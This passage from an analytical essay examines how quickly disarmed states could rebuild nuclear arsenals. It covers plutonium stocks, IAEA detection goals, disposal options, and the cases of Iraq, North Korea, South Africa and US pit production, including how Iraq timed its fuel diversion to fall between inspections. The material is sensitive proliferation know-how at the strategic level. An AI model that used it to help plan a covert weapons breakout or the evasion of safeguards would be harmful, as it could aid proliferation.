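A reader of Lewis's blog who knew the Japanese press believed that officials had leaked the study to make China put more pressure on North Korea. If that was the aim, a shorter estimate of the time needed to build a weapon would have worked better, and ministers had been hinting at one since North Korea's nuclear test that October.

The two figures have different end points and assume different sources of plutonium. People who say six months usually mean a single explosive device, and they assume Japan would use plutonium it already has. The end point in the 2006 study was a prototype warhead small enough for a missile. *The Sankei Article on Japanese Nukes* (Lewis, 2006) reports that the study also assumed that plutonium from Japan's power reactors was unsuitable, that expanding the enrichment plant was unrealistic, and that the quickest way was to extract plutonium from another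 type of reactor. Reuters' *Nuclear warhead would take Japan 3-5 yrs* (2006) adds that Japan would first have had to build that reactor. The study therefore put M at several years, even though Japan had tonnes of plutonium in store.

Lewis found this reasonable. An official asking for billions would want material made for weapons and a warhead that fits its missile, while a commentator can assume that a government would improvise with reactor fuel.

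Estimates were still split in the same way in 2025. In Reuters' *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable*, a senior lawmaker says that Japan could build a nuclear weapon in as little as six months, while Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at a Washington think tank, estimates a couple of years for a device small enough to go on a missile. Albessard (2026), in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, favours the longer estimates because Japan has not fully mastered several of the technologies a warhead needs. He also doubts that Japan could hide such a programme from China, North Korea or Russia, so Japan would be in greater danger during the months or years of work.

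A former nuclear power would not need to spend years learning to make a warhead that fits a missile. It could still be delayed if the 2006 study's other premise is right and ordinary power-reactor plutonium is unsuitable.

### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

Power reactors produce reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a larger share of isotopes undesirable in weapons than the weapon-grade plutonium from military reactors.

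Fetter thought the difference between weapon-grade and reactor-grade plutonium mattered little. He accepted that reactor-grade plutonium complicates weapon design, but held that the nuclear powers could build effective weapons from it, and that anyone able to make a bomb with weapon-grade plutonium could probably make one almost as good with reactor-grade. Mian and von Hippel also treat civilian plutonium as usable in weapons. The IAEA applies its 8 kg "significant quantity" to both grades.

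Doubts about making weapons from power-reactor plutonium have mostly concerned Japan. The 2006 study, in the translation Lewis gives, calls the use of power-reactor fuel "impossible". A 2003 study for the Stimson Center, which Lewis considered the best technical discussion, also assumed that Japan would avoid such plutonium and judged the country to be far from a weapon. Nautilus Institute's *Can Japan Go Nuclear In Months?* questions the common belief that Japan could easily turn its stock into weapon-grade material.

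These doubts matter somewhat for a country that would be building its first warhead and would want it to be reliable, but much less for one that has built thousands, which is the kind of state Fetter was writing about. If "impossible" meant that no state could do it, the study contradicts Fetter, but a newspaper's one-line summary is weak evidence for so strong a claim. The question may not arise for Russia and the United States, because much of the material they have set aside from their weapons programmes is weapon-grade.

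### Detection within a week

The shorter M is, the sooner inspectors must detect a diversion. Fetter wanted the one-month detection goal cut to a week or less because he expected a former nuclear power to turn diverted material into a finished weapon component "in a matter of days". He allowed a month for design and fabrication. If such a state has its first bomb after that month, and inspectors also take a month to detect the diversion, B − D is zero. If they take a week, B − D is about three weeks, or less if the state had prepared the other parts beforehand.

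Fetter thought that coming near that goal at a large plant would require automatic instruments to track the plutonium almost in real time, and that operators might have to share all their data with inspectors as they collect it. The accounting would have to be very exact, because at Rokkasho's full capacity a 1% error in measuring a year's output would be 66 kg, or eight significant quantities. Fetter expected this change and his other reforms, such as extending inspection to the nuclear powers, to at least triple the IAEA's safeguards budget, then about $80 million a year. He considered that cheap by the standards of arms control.

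Most of the declared plutonium is currently under no detection goal. IPFM counts 232 of the 379 declared tonnes as outside international safeguards, nearly all of it owned by Britain, Russia and the United States. Its owners have promised not to use it for weapons, but the IAEA does not inspect it.

### How much time disposal adds

Governments can also lengthen M by getting rid of the material or putting it out of reach. A state that wants to rearm will take the quickest route available, so closing one route does not lengthen M while a quicker one stays open. For instance, blending down all of a state's HEU would not delay it if it still had separated plutonium in storage.

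The table compares the options for plutonium in a state with no HEU and no enrichment plant. *Defining Disarmament*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the time for burial, and the other times come from Fetter.

| What the state has done | Its quickest way back | Time to obtain material |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped separating plutonium but kept its stock | Use the stock | none |
| Buried its stock and closed its reprocessing plant | Dig the stock up | weeks |
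| Removed its stock but kept its reprocessing plant | Separate more from used fuel | one to two months |
| Removed its stock and its reprocessing plant | Build a new plant | six to twelve months |

Ending plutonium separation adds six months or more to the time needed to rebuild, but only if the state also gives up its existing separated plutonium and its separation plants. The economic case for ending it is strong. Fetter and, later, Mian and von Hippel found that fuel made from separated plutonium costs far more than it is worth. Mian and von Hippel still judged a ban politically infeasible, because China, France, India, Japan and Russia all had programmes to separate plutonium. Used fuel would also remain, and Japan's contains about 200 tonnes of plutonium.

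Blending down highly enriched uranium (HEU), by mixing it with enough natural or low-enriched uranium, makes it unusable in weapons. Russia blended down 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough by the usual measure for 20,000 warheads, and sold the result to the United States as reactor fuel, with the last delivery in 2013. That fuel was about 5% U-235, so most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon had already been done. CSIS therefore goes too far, at least for the Russian material, in holding that blending leaves HEU no more threatening than uranium in the ground. A state with a large enrichment plant could reverse the blending quickly, though a state without one would have to build it first. Plutonium can't be made safe in the same way because there is no harmless natural plutonium to dilute it with.

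For some years, the United States planned to dilute its surplus plutonium and bury it deep underground. The buried material would lack the intense radioactivity that makes used fuel hard to handle. CSIS objects that the state that owned the site could dig up the plutonium within weeks, perhaps in secret, and possibly faster and more cheaply than it could make more in a reactor. CSIS gives no calculation to support its estimate of weeks. But even if recovery took several months, burial would delay rearmament less than leaving the plutonium in used fuel with no plant to reprocess it.

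Reactors can burn plutonium, but ordinary fuel made with plutonium also breeds more of it. CSIS describes an experimental fuel that avoids this and could consume about 80% of its plutonium in one pass. Disposing of plutonium this way would take many reactors running for a long time, and any of them could make new plutonium within months if its owner changed the fuel.

**International custody.** Fetter suggested that an international agency could run the reprocessing and enrichment plants and store plutonium fuel. If the store is on the state's own territory, this adds almost nothing to M, because the government could send in troops to seize the material. It does shorten the detection delay, since the seizure would be known at once. Storing the material abroad works much better. For example, Japan still owns 34.5 tonnes of plutonium held in Britain and France, but a Japanese weapons programme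 could not use it.

Most governments with large stocks have lately moved away from disposal. IPFM reports that the United States ended its programme to dilute and bury plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry, and that Russia formally left the two countries' disposal agreement that October. France has said that it will reuse plutonium and uranium from its old warheads in new ones as necessary. Britain, by contrast, decided in January 2025 to immobilize its civilian plutonium in a stable solid and eventually bury it, and IPFM (2025) reported a step toward disposal that December. A future government would have to dig up the solid and then separate the plutonium from it, which should take longer than recovering plutonium that had only been buried. Until the work is done, Britain's 116.8 tonnes stay in store, and M for a disarmed Britain would be zero.

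## The record of Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Few states have done anything that would test these calculations. Iraq tried in 1990 to turn civilian highly enriched uranium into a bomb. North Korea restarted a frozen plutonium programme at the end of 2002. South Africa dismantled a small arsenal in 1990 and 1991 but kept the uranium from it.

### Iraq's crash programme

By August 1990, when it invaded Kuwait, Iraq had spent more than $1 billion on at least five methods of enriching uranium and still could not make its own weapons material. It did have some highly enriched uranium in research-reactor fuel, which the IAEA inspected. In mid-August the leadership ordered that this fuel be diverted and a weapon built within six months. Albright (1997) reconstructed the plan in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, using Iraqi documents, interviews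 and his own work with the inspectors.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Iraq formally decides to build nuclear weapons, the first by summer 1991 |
| Mid-August 1990 | The leadership orders the crash programme |
| 22 November 1990 | IAEA inspectors find that Iraq has diverted nothing |
| Mid-January 1991 | Allied bombing stops the work, already several months late |
| Mid-February 1991 | The six-month deadline |
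| Middle to end of 1991 | Likely completion without the war, in the inspectors' later judgement |
| February 1994 | The last of the HEU leaves Iraq |
| August 1995 | Iraq discloses the crash programme |

Inspectors from the Action Team, which the IAEA set up for Iraq after the war, thought that Iraq could have finished an explosive device by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved certain technical problems. That is about 10 to 16 months after the order, or roughly two to three times as long as planned. A missile warhead would have taken significantly longer.

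The size of the overrun depends on which target is right. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* gives April 1991 as the target for completing the final stage. British intelligence understood from Iraq's 1995 disclosures that the goal had been a weapon within a year. If that was the goal, the programme may have been close to schedule when the bombing began.

Iraq's M stayed well above zero even though it had HEU. The IAEA's conversion time of up to three months for such fuel assumes working facilities, and Iraq still lacked some of them five months after the order. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, blamed deficiencies in enrichment, in recovering uranium from the fuel and in the weapon design. Inspectors later accounted for all the fuel, according to Garry Dillon, who described the Action Team's record for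 the Carnegie Endowment.

It is uncertain whether Iraq had enough uranium for a bomb. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), a British public inquiry into the 2003 war, quotes an August 1995 assessment by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advises British ministers. The committee held that the fuel had contained too little material for a bomb. Hussein Kamel, the defector who had run the programme, had reportedly claimed that Iraq was three months from a weapon when the Gulf War began in mid-January 1991, but the committee thought this very unlikely. Kamel may have been repeating the official schedule, since three months from then would have been mid-April, the date in the Middle East Policy Council's account. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by contrast, describes a plan for one or two weapons, and the Action Team's estimate implies that its members thought one was possible.

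Iraq apparently timed the diversion around the inspectors. It intended to move the fuel after the IAEA's routine visit in November 1990, according to the Middle East Policy Council. If the next visit had come six months later, in May 1991, and Iraq had finished a weapon in April as planned, nobody would have noticed the missing fuel until afterwards, and B − D would have been negative. At the pace the Action Team thought realistic, inspectors would instead have discovered the missing fuel one to seven months before the weapon was ready.

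Iraq later said that it had abandoned the plan because the IAEA would have detected it, which would be a notable success for safeguards. But Iraq was then trying to get sanctions lifted and had good reason to appear restrained. Albright writes that the bombing stopped the effort, and that Iraq is believed to have resumed parts of it after the war until inspectors arrived in May 1991. The order stayed secret for five years. Inspectors looking for missing fuel could not have discovered the plan, because its managers had not yet moved any.

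### Iraq's own enrichment plants

Iraq's main programme, which was meant to produce HEU domestically, was further behind. The 1988 plan allowed about three years for a first weapon. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) concluded that a device made with Iraqi uranium would not have been available before late 1992. In an article for War on the Rocks, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who wrote a history of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, put the likely date in the mid-1990s. By these estimates, a first weapon would have taken at least four years and perhaps seven.

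A calculation from plant capacity would have missed most of this delay. Iraq designed its first large enrichment plant, at Al Tarmiya, to produce 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. At that rate the plant would have made a significant quantity in less than two years. The Iraq Survey Group reported that when the programme ended in early 1991, Iraq had started to bring equipment into use there and had produced micrograms of enriched uranium. Albright thought problems with the machines would have kept the plant and its planned twin from reaching their intended output for many years. Iran's centrifuges, by contrast, were running, and inspectors could check what they produced.

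Some of Iraq's trouble was managerial. In August 1987 one research group broke away from the rest of the enrichment programme. Albright reports that inspectors attributed the split mainly to a clash between the group's leader and the programme's head, along with the group's doubts about the main enrichment method. The breakaway group made little progress on centrifuges until German engineers brought it European designs in 1988. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, argues that nuclear weapons programmes often fail for internal reasons. Braut-Hegghammer reports that Libya's programme failed this way repeatedly over three decades. Iraq is a less clear example, since she thinks its programme would most likely have succeeded if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait.

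### Iraq after 1991

After the war Iraq had thousands of trained people but soon had no weapons material. Inspectors destroyed more than 50,000 square metres of factory floor. The IAEA shipped out the highly enriched uranium in five consignments between November 1991 and February 1994, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation by the Federation of American Scientists.

The CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. It estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for one bomb if both sanctions and inspections ended. This agrees with Fetter's later estimate of five years or more for a developing country with little nuclear infrastructure. Albright added that Iraq could cut the time to less than a year if it obtained the material illicitly abroad, and perhaps to a few weeks if it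 had already made everything else. By these figures, the lack of material accounted for at least four of the five to seven years.

They also assume that Iraq's knowledge would last. FAS wrote in November 1998 that fissile material was all Iraq lacked for a bomb. The Iraq Survey Group, which could visit the sites and question the scientists, found instead that Iraq's ability to restart the programme had "progressively decayed" after 1991. This happened even though the government had moved many of its nuclear scientists into related work, stopped them from leaving the country and later raised their pay. The CIA's estimate was never tested, because the Iraq Survey Group found no concerted effort to rebuild.

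### North Korea's restart

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. The reactor, the reprocessing plant and about 8,000 used fuel rods stayed in place, and the IAEA kept the rods under seal. Outside estimates put the plutonium in the rods at roughly 25 kg, or about three significant quantities. The freeze is near the low end of the scale that Cliff and colleagues proposed, since North Korea had dismantled nothing and could reverse the freeze by breaking the seals.

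The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium.

| Date | Event | Time since the freeze ended |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces the end of the freeze | – |
| 31 December 2002 | The last IAEA inspectors leave on its orders | 19 days |
| 10 January 2003 | It announces its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which it had renounced nuclear weapons | 1 month |
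| 30 June 2003 | It finishes separating the plutonium, by its own account | 6½ months |
| 10 February 2005 | It declares that it has made nuclear weapons | 26 months |
| 9 October 2006 | It carries out its first nuclear test | 46 months |

North Korea therefore took about six and a half months to obtain separated plutonium, if it told the truth. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited Yongbyon in January 2004. He saw that the rods were gone from their storage pool, and his hosts showed him a sample of what they said was plutonium. He could not confirm that they had processed all the rods.

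Fetter estimated one to two months for a state that has given up its plutonium but kept its reprocessing plants. North Korea's figure is longer, but it covers reprocessing the whole stock of rods and restarting a plant that had been idle for more than eight years. The first significant quantity, about a third of the total, must have been ready sooner. The two figures are compatible, although a plant that has been shut for years probably needs more time than Fetter estimated.

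North Korea's first test came 39 months after the plutonium was ready. That interval is only a rough measure of W (the weaponization time), because nobody outside North Korea knows when it could first have tested. It was negotiating with the United States and four other countries for most of that period and may have delayed a test for diplomatic reasons. If its February 2005 declaration that it had nuclear weapons was true, it had them 19 months after the plutonium was ready. But the test yielded less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the yield of the 1945 bombs, so the device probably did not work as intended even after 39 months.

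North Korean engineers may also have started work on a weapon long before 2002, in which case W was longer than 39 months. US intelligence had suspected since the early 1990s that the country had separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs before the freeze.

North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced each step, so the detection delay D was close to zero, and other governments had almost four years to respond between the end of the freeze and the test. That is nearly four times the one-year breakout time that US negotiators later sought for Iran, yet the talks did not prevent the test. A long breakout time gives other states a chance to respond, but they also need an effective response and the will to use it.

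### South Africa's six weapons

The closest match to a disarmed state with a civilian nuclear industry is South Africa. It built six nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s and is the only country to have dismantled an arsenal that it had built itself, according to Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*. (Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up weapons that they had inherited from the Soviet Union.)

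South Africa's programme was small. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that at its peak it could produce only one or two weapons a year and used a tiny fraction of the defence budget. When the government cancelled it in 1989, engineers were about to develop more advanced weapons, including missile warheads. Dismantling began in July 1990 and took about a year. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but President F. W. de Klerk did not tell the public about the weapons until March 1993, after officials had destroyed the design documents.

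South Africa kept its power reactors, its research reactor and, until the mid-1990s, a plant that enriched uranium for fuel. It also kept the HEU removed from its weapons, put it under safeguards, and has since used part of it to make medical isotopes. Fetter wrote in 1996 that the international community had concluded that South Africa had disarmed completely. It had no weapons left, but the HEU and the enrichment plant kept it well short of the high end of Cliff and colleagues' scale. They suggest that "unarmed" may describe a state without weapons better than "disarmed", and the word suits South Africa in the early 1990s.

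South Africa never tried to rebuild, so its rebuilding time can only be calculated. Its uranium was in store, so M is near zero. Fetter estimates that a former nuclear-weapon state would need one month to design and fabricate a bomb, which would give South Africa a first weapon about a month after the decision. He was writing mainly about the large nuclear powers, though, and South Africa's own record of one or two weapons a year, or six to twelve months for each, suggests a slower pace.

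At its original rate of production, South Africa would have needed three to six years to replace all six weapons. It would probably have worked faster with the uranium already enriched, since enrichment had been a large part of the original effort. The time saved depends on whether uranium supply or workshop capacity had limited production. An estimate of one month to one year for the first weapon seems fair for 1991, when the staff had just finished dismantling the old ones. The estimate would have grown after that, as people moved to other jobs and the country lacked the documents to train replacements.

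Since the HEU stayed within the government's reach, South Africa's best protection against rearmament was that its government no longer wanted the weapons.

### Applying the record to a major nuclear power

None of these states was a former major nuclear power rebuilding in the open. Iraq was secretly trying to make its first weapon during an international crisis. North Korea worked openly but had never tested a weapon. South Africa had built an arsenal, but it never reversed its decision to disarm.

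Iraq and North Korea are therefore poor guides to W for a state like Russia or the United States, because they had to develop a weapon they had never tested. Learning how took, or in Iraq's case would have taken, much of the time between having the material and having a bomb. North Korea's 39 months are thus not evidence against Fetter's estimate of one month for a state with proven designs.

Iraq's schedule overrun may be a better guide to what would happen in a large state. Iraq's leaders set a deadline to suit the crisis, and their engineers fell behind even though they had priority and enough staff. Officials in a large state could make the same mistake, especially if the plants and teams in their plans existed mostly on paper. But a large state would have more ways to make up for lost time, since it could put several teams on the same problem or buy equipment that Iraq had to smuggle.

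Political decisions affected the timing in every case, and a calculation based on stocks and machines leaves them out. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan says that technical studies often neglect the politics that help determine whether a government can build a weapon, while political scientists often neglect the technology. Iraq began its crash programme because of its invasion of Kuwait, and the war that followed ended the programme, although the coalition that bombed Iraq did not know it existed. North Korea's leaders chose when to test, and de Klerk's government in South Africa chose to disarm.

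The same kinds of decision could lengthen or shorten a major power's rebuilding time. Its government might hesitate for months over the risk of war, or hurry because its rivals had started rebuilding too. It would also probably want many more weapons than any of these three states planned, and their histories provide almost no evidence of how fast a state can go from one new warhead to hundreds. States that kept their arsenals but let production lapse, such as the United States with its plutonium pits, provide better evidence.

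## Restarting warhead production after skills are lost

The United States stopped making plutonium pits in 1989 and new warheads in 1991. It lost much less than a disarmed state would, because it kept thousands of finished warheads, the laboratories that designed them and the plant that assembled them. But parts of its production lapsed, and its attempts to restart them are the best public evidence of how long weapons skills last without use.

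### Pit production since 1989

During the Cold War, the Rocky Flats plant near Denver made hundreds of pits a year for American warheads. In February 2002, more than twelve years after the plant stopped making them, Under Secretary of Defense Douglas Feith told the Senate that the United States would need "nearly a decade and a large investment of money" before it could produce a new warhead. *A Breakdown of Breakout*, Bukharin's 2002 study of American and Russian production, quotes the statement as part of the Pentagon's case for storing retired warheads instead of destroying them.

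The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs the effort to restore pit production. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) is the source for most of the milestones up to 2019. The dates after 2024 are official targets or expectations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Rocky Flats stops making pits |
| 2007–2011 | Los Alamos makes 31 pits for an existing warhead, the W88 |
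| 2018 | NNSA plans for 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River, South Carolina |
| 2019 | Congress requires the capacity to make 80 a year |
| 1 October 2024 | NNSA certifies the first pit of the current programme, for the W87-1 warhead |
| End of 2028 | Los Alamos reaches 60 a year |
| 2030 | Los Alamos reaches 80 a year |
| September 2035 | Builders complete the Savannah River plant |

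Whether Feith was right depends on what counts as restarting production. Five years after he spoke, Los Alamos was making pits again, but only about six a year. The first certified pit for the W87-1, the warhead that will arm the next land-based missile, came 22 years after he spoke.

For much of that time the government was in no hurry. Bukharin quotes General John Gordon, a former head of NNSA, as seeing no need for a modern pit factory for at least 15 years. The Department of Energy was then designing one for 500 pits a year, but never built it. The current plan dates from 2018, and the first pit was certified six years later. Reaching 80 pits a year will take twelve years from 2018 if the 2030 target holds, or seventeen if the country has to wait for Savannah River.

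The government could restore production slowly because its old pits are lasting. JASON, a group of scientists that advises it, concluded in 2006 that most types of warhead had minimum lifetimes of more than a century. In March 2026 it found that the pits were ageing slowly and that the changes did not cast doubt on present performance, though it still recommended restoring production as insurance. A government with no warheads would have much stronger reasons to hurry if it saw a rival rebuilding.

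By 2026 the US government was trying to speed up pit production. A February NNSA memo set a target of 60 pits a year (Liang 2026, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*). Two months later Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" production. He wanted Los Alamos to make 100 pits in total during the current administration and 80 a year as soon as 2030 (Salem 2026, *EnergySec*).

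It is hard to tell from outside how close Los Alamos is to making 30 pits a year. The law required at least 10 pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in fiscal 2025 and 30 in fiscal 2026, but NNSA declined to tell The Washington Times whether it was meeting the requirement. In March 2026 the laboratory's director said it was ahead of schedule to reach 30 a year by 2028, which suggests that he did not expect 30 in fiscal 2026.

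The Savannah River plant is still in early construction. NNSA expects to complete it between late 2031 and mid-2035, but some of its employees told auditors they doubted this timeline. In October 2026, the agency set a cost baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s and then stopped. When NNSA set out to refurbish the W76, it needed more Fogbank but no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records of the process, according to an audit quoted in domain-b's *US forgets how to manufacture Trident missile warhead component* (2009), and the old plant had been gone since the 1990s.

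The engineers had a tentative process by March 2007, but the material failed its final tests. NNSA made the problem a top priority that September and failed again. It found a workable method about a year later, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), put the cost of dealing with the problem at $69 million. The first refurbished warhead, planned for September 2007, was ready in September 2008.

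NNSA needed longer than that one-year overrun to recover the skill, because the original schedule already included time to build a new plant and work out the process there.

People disagreed about whether lost expertise or poor management was to blame. The *Los Angeles Times* took a later delay to the same warhead as support for long-standing fears that expertise was eroding as Cold War engineers retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, replied that the audit showed terrible management, not a lack of expertise. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, agreed that NNSA had managed Fogbank badly, but said the agency had since resolved the problem and that a different part had caused the later delay.

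GAO's findings support critics who blame the overrun on NNSA's management. NNSA had recognized the risk early and sensibly planned to build the new plant in good time, practise in an existing pilot plant meanwhile, and consider a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late because its schedule was unrealistic, officials disagreed over safety guidelines, and the warhead's programme manager had no authority over construction. NNSA also did not use the pilot plant as planned and put off considering the substitute until late. GAO thought following the plan might have prevented the delay.

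But the Center goes too far when it denies that NNSA lacked expertise. GAO states that NNSA lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank, which is why it needed a plan. Good management might have kept the recovery on schedule, but NNSA would still have had to relearn a process it had used about two decades earlier.

NNSA eventually developed a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make, so a state rebuilding its arsenal might do better to replace a lost material than to recreate it. But when NNSA refurbished the B61 bomb in the same years, it spent an extra $11 million on a substitute for another material and then could not produce it. It met its deadline only because officials relaxed some requirements, cut the number of bombs by more than two-thirds, and let it reuse material from decommissioned bombs, which a fully disarmed state would not have.

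Old stocks can also hide the loss of a skill for a long time, because the warheads in service don't show whether a state can still make the materials in them. For two decades, the United States relied on a limited supply of another specialized warhead material, made years before. NNSA did not qualify its Y-12 plant in Tennessee to resume production until November 2026, according to *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (NNSA, 2026). Specialists from two weapons laboratories first had to check the process and the product.

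### Tacit knowledge

Better records would have helped with Fogbank, but some knowledge is hard to record. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists of technology, based an argument about disarmament on this difficulty in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is what skilled people know but cannot fully write down, such as when to trust a calculation. New designers acquire it by working for years beside experienced ones.

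MacKenzie and Spinardi relied on the recollections of weapons designers, who stressed the role of judgement in their work, and on the history of other countries' programmes. If written information were enough, copying a bomb should be much faster than inventing one. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years, from 1945 to 1949. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, needed nearly six years from its January 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test.

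Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded in a 1995 paper that if design work stopped and a generation of designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. A later government could still build them, but would have to reinvent part of the work.

Those earlier programmes spent much of the four or six years building reactors and producing plutonium, so their timelines are weak evidence about the effect of designers' skills. A disarmed state with stored plutonium would not need to produce it.

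A state rebuilding its weapons might need much less tacit knowledge than the American laboratories use today. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, when nobody had built a nuclear weapon, and its scientists tested one about 27 months later, in July 1945. A large state that had lost all its weapons experience would still know that such weapons work, and it would have far better computers and decades of published physics. For a simple first-generation weapon, 27 months is therefore a reasonable upper limit on weaponization time, provided that the state can assemble comparable talent and money.

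Refurbishing a modern warhead is in some ways harder than building a crude weapon. The US National Nuclear Security Administration must show, without a nuclear test, that a compact, complicated weapon still meets military requirements after some of its parts have been replaced. Small differences from the original therefore matter a great deal. A government in an emergency could accept a heavier and less reliable weapon, or test it. Tacit knowledge would matter more if the government needed a warhead for an existing missile, since a crude device might not fit.

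*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) examines how a state might try to keep its weapons skills after disarming. Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, interviewed experts at the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories and drew on American experience since the Cold War. He mainly considered a major power that deliberately kept the ability to rebuild, to deter others from cheating. Even this state would have trouble relearning skills, managing its workforce and retaining knowledge, and it would have to keep the programme from decaying over the years.

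Ford's planners would not know how many weapons they might have to rebuild, which makes it hard to decide how many people and plants to keep. Decay would also be hard to prevent, because able young engineers might not want to spend a career preparing for work that their government hopes never to order, and a finance ministry would find the programme easy to cut. A state that kept only its civilian nuclear industry, with no policy of preserving weapons skills, would probably lose them faster, because its reactor and fuel-plant staff would practise handling nuclear material but not building warheads.

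The American cases suggest that production skills can be mostly lost after about two decades without practice. That fits the length of a career, since someone who was 30 when Rocky Flats stopped making pits was 65 when NNSA certified the new pit. Skills can survive longer where related work continues. Los Alamos made its 31 pits after an 18-year gap in production.

Fetter's estimate that a former nuclear power might design and fabricate a bomb in one month is most plausible in the first years after disarmament. Twenty or thirty years later, one to two years seems a safer estimate for a simple weapon.

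### Delay from peacetime rules

Lost skills account for only part of the time the United States has taken to restart pit production. Los Alamos National Laboratory built the first pit for the W87-1 in the summer of 2024, inspected it extensively and had it approved on 1 October. By then, NNSA and its laboratories and plants had worked for more than eight years on the processes for qualifying, certifying and accepting the pit, according to NNSA (2024). Any programme would need some of that work, but a government that wanted a few weapons quickly could settle for fewer checks.

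Uranium processing in the same complex is a useful comparison because the United States never stopped doing it. NNSA still processes uranium at Y-12 in an 80-year-old building. The replacement is nearly $4 billion over budget and eight years behind schedule for full operations, according to GAO (2025). Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain most of that delay, since the old building is still running.

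GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that the combined delays of NNSA's construction projects grew from 9 years in 2023 to 30 years in June 2025, and their combined cost overruns from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion. According to officials and documents, the main causes were poor management by contractors, poor work by suppliers and rising prices. The earlier refurbishment of the W87 warhead ran about two years late, and GAO traced many of its problems to inadequate management and unclear leadership.

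Pit production has had similar problems. In 2020, GAO asked for a single master schedule covering all the plutonium work, but NNSA still had not produced one by December 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). Equipment for making 30 pits a year at Los Alamos arrived late, partly because NNSA had prioritized finishing the first pit.

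A government in a hurry can relax some of these constraints. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) accuse NNSA of already doing so by cutting corners on safety and bypassing financial oversight. They consider this reckless because the old pits are in good condition. If they are right about what NNSA is doing, the next few years will show how much time such shortcuts save. Going from one certified pit in October 2024 to a rate of 60 a year by the end of 2028 would take a little over four years.

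Even in an emergency, a state would need time to get trained staff and specialized equipment, however much it spent, and an accident in a plutonium building could stop work for months. Iraq's crash programme fell behind schedule even though it had priority and few peacetime rules. A large state racing to rebuild would probably finish sooner than the American dates, but nobody has shown how much sooner.

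### The scarcest component sets the rate

A state needs one pit for a first weapon but a steady supply of every component for an arsenal. In 2002, Bukharin estimated how fast the United States and Russia could build new warheads if they ran their plants on an emergency basis. Stocks and plants have changed since then, so his figures are out of date, but his method still works.

Bukharin first estimated how many warheads the United States could assemble each year. Pantex, the main American assembly plant, could dismantle 3,500 to 4,500 a year. Assembling a warhead takes about as much work as dismantling one, so he assumed that Pantex could also assemble 3,500 a year. A smaller site in Nevada might add 500, for a total of 4,000.

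Russia published no such figures, so he estimated them from its arsenal in the 1980s. He assumed 30,000 deployed warheads, each spending three years in service and then a year in the plants and storage, which implied 40,000 in all. If a warhead lasted ten years, the plants had to build 4,000 a year and dismantle another 4,000 to keep the total steady. They also refurbished 6,000, making 14,000 operations a year. Two of the four plants were closing, so he halved this to get a worst case of 7,000 new warheads a year.

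In Russia, however, the main limit was pit production rather than assembly, because Russian pits also lasted only 10 to 15 years and the country kept few spares. Its two pit plants had together made perhaps 4,000 a year, but one had reportedly stopped defence work. That left Russia able to make at most 2,000 pits, and therefore 2,000 warheads, a year. The United States could make almost no new pits, but it had about 5,000 in storage.

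A simple formula captures the reasoning. If A is the number of warheads that a state can assemble in a year, S its stock of spare pits and p the number of new pits it makes in a year, the most warheads it can build in t years is

N(t) = the smaller of A × t and S + p × t.

The table applies this to Bukharin's upper estimates, counting Russia's spare pits as zero and using the 50 pits a year then planned for Los Alamos.

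| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly capacity a year | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Spare pits | 5,000 | 0 |
| New pits a year | 50 | 2,000 |
| New warheads after one year | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| After two years | 5,100 | 4,000 |
| After five years | 5,250 | 10,000 |

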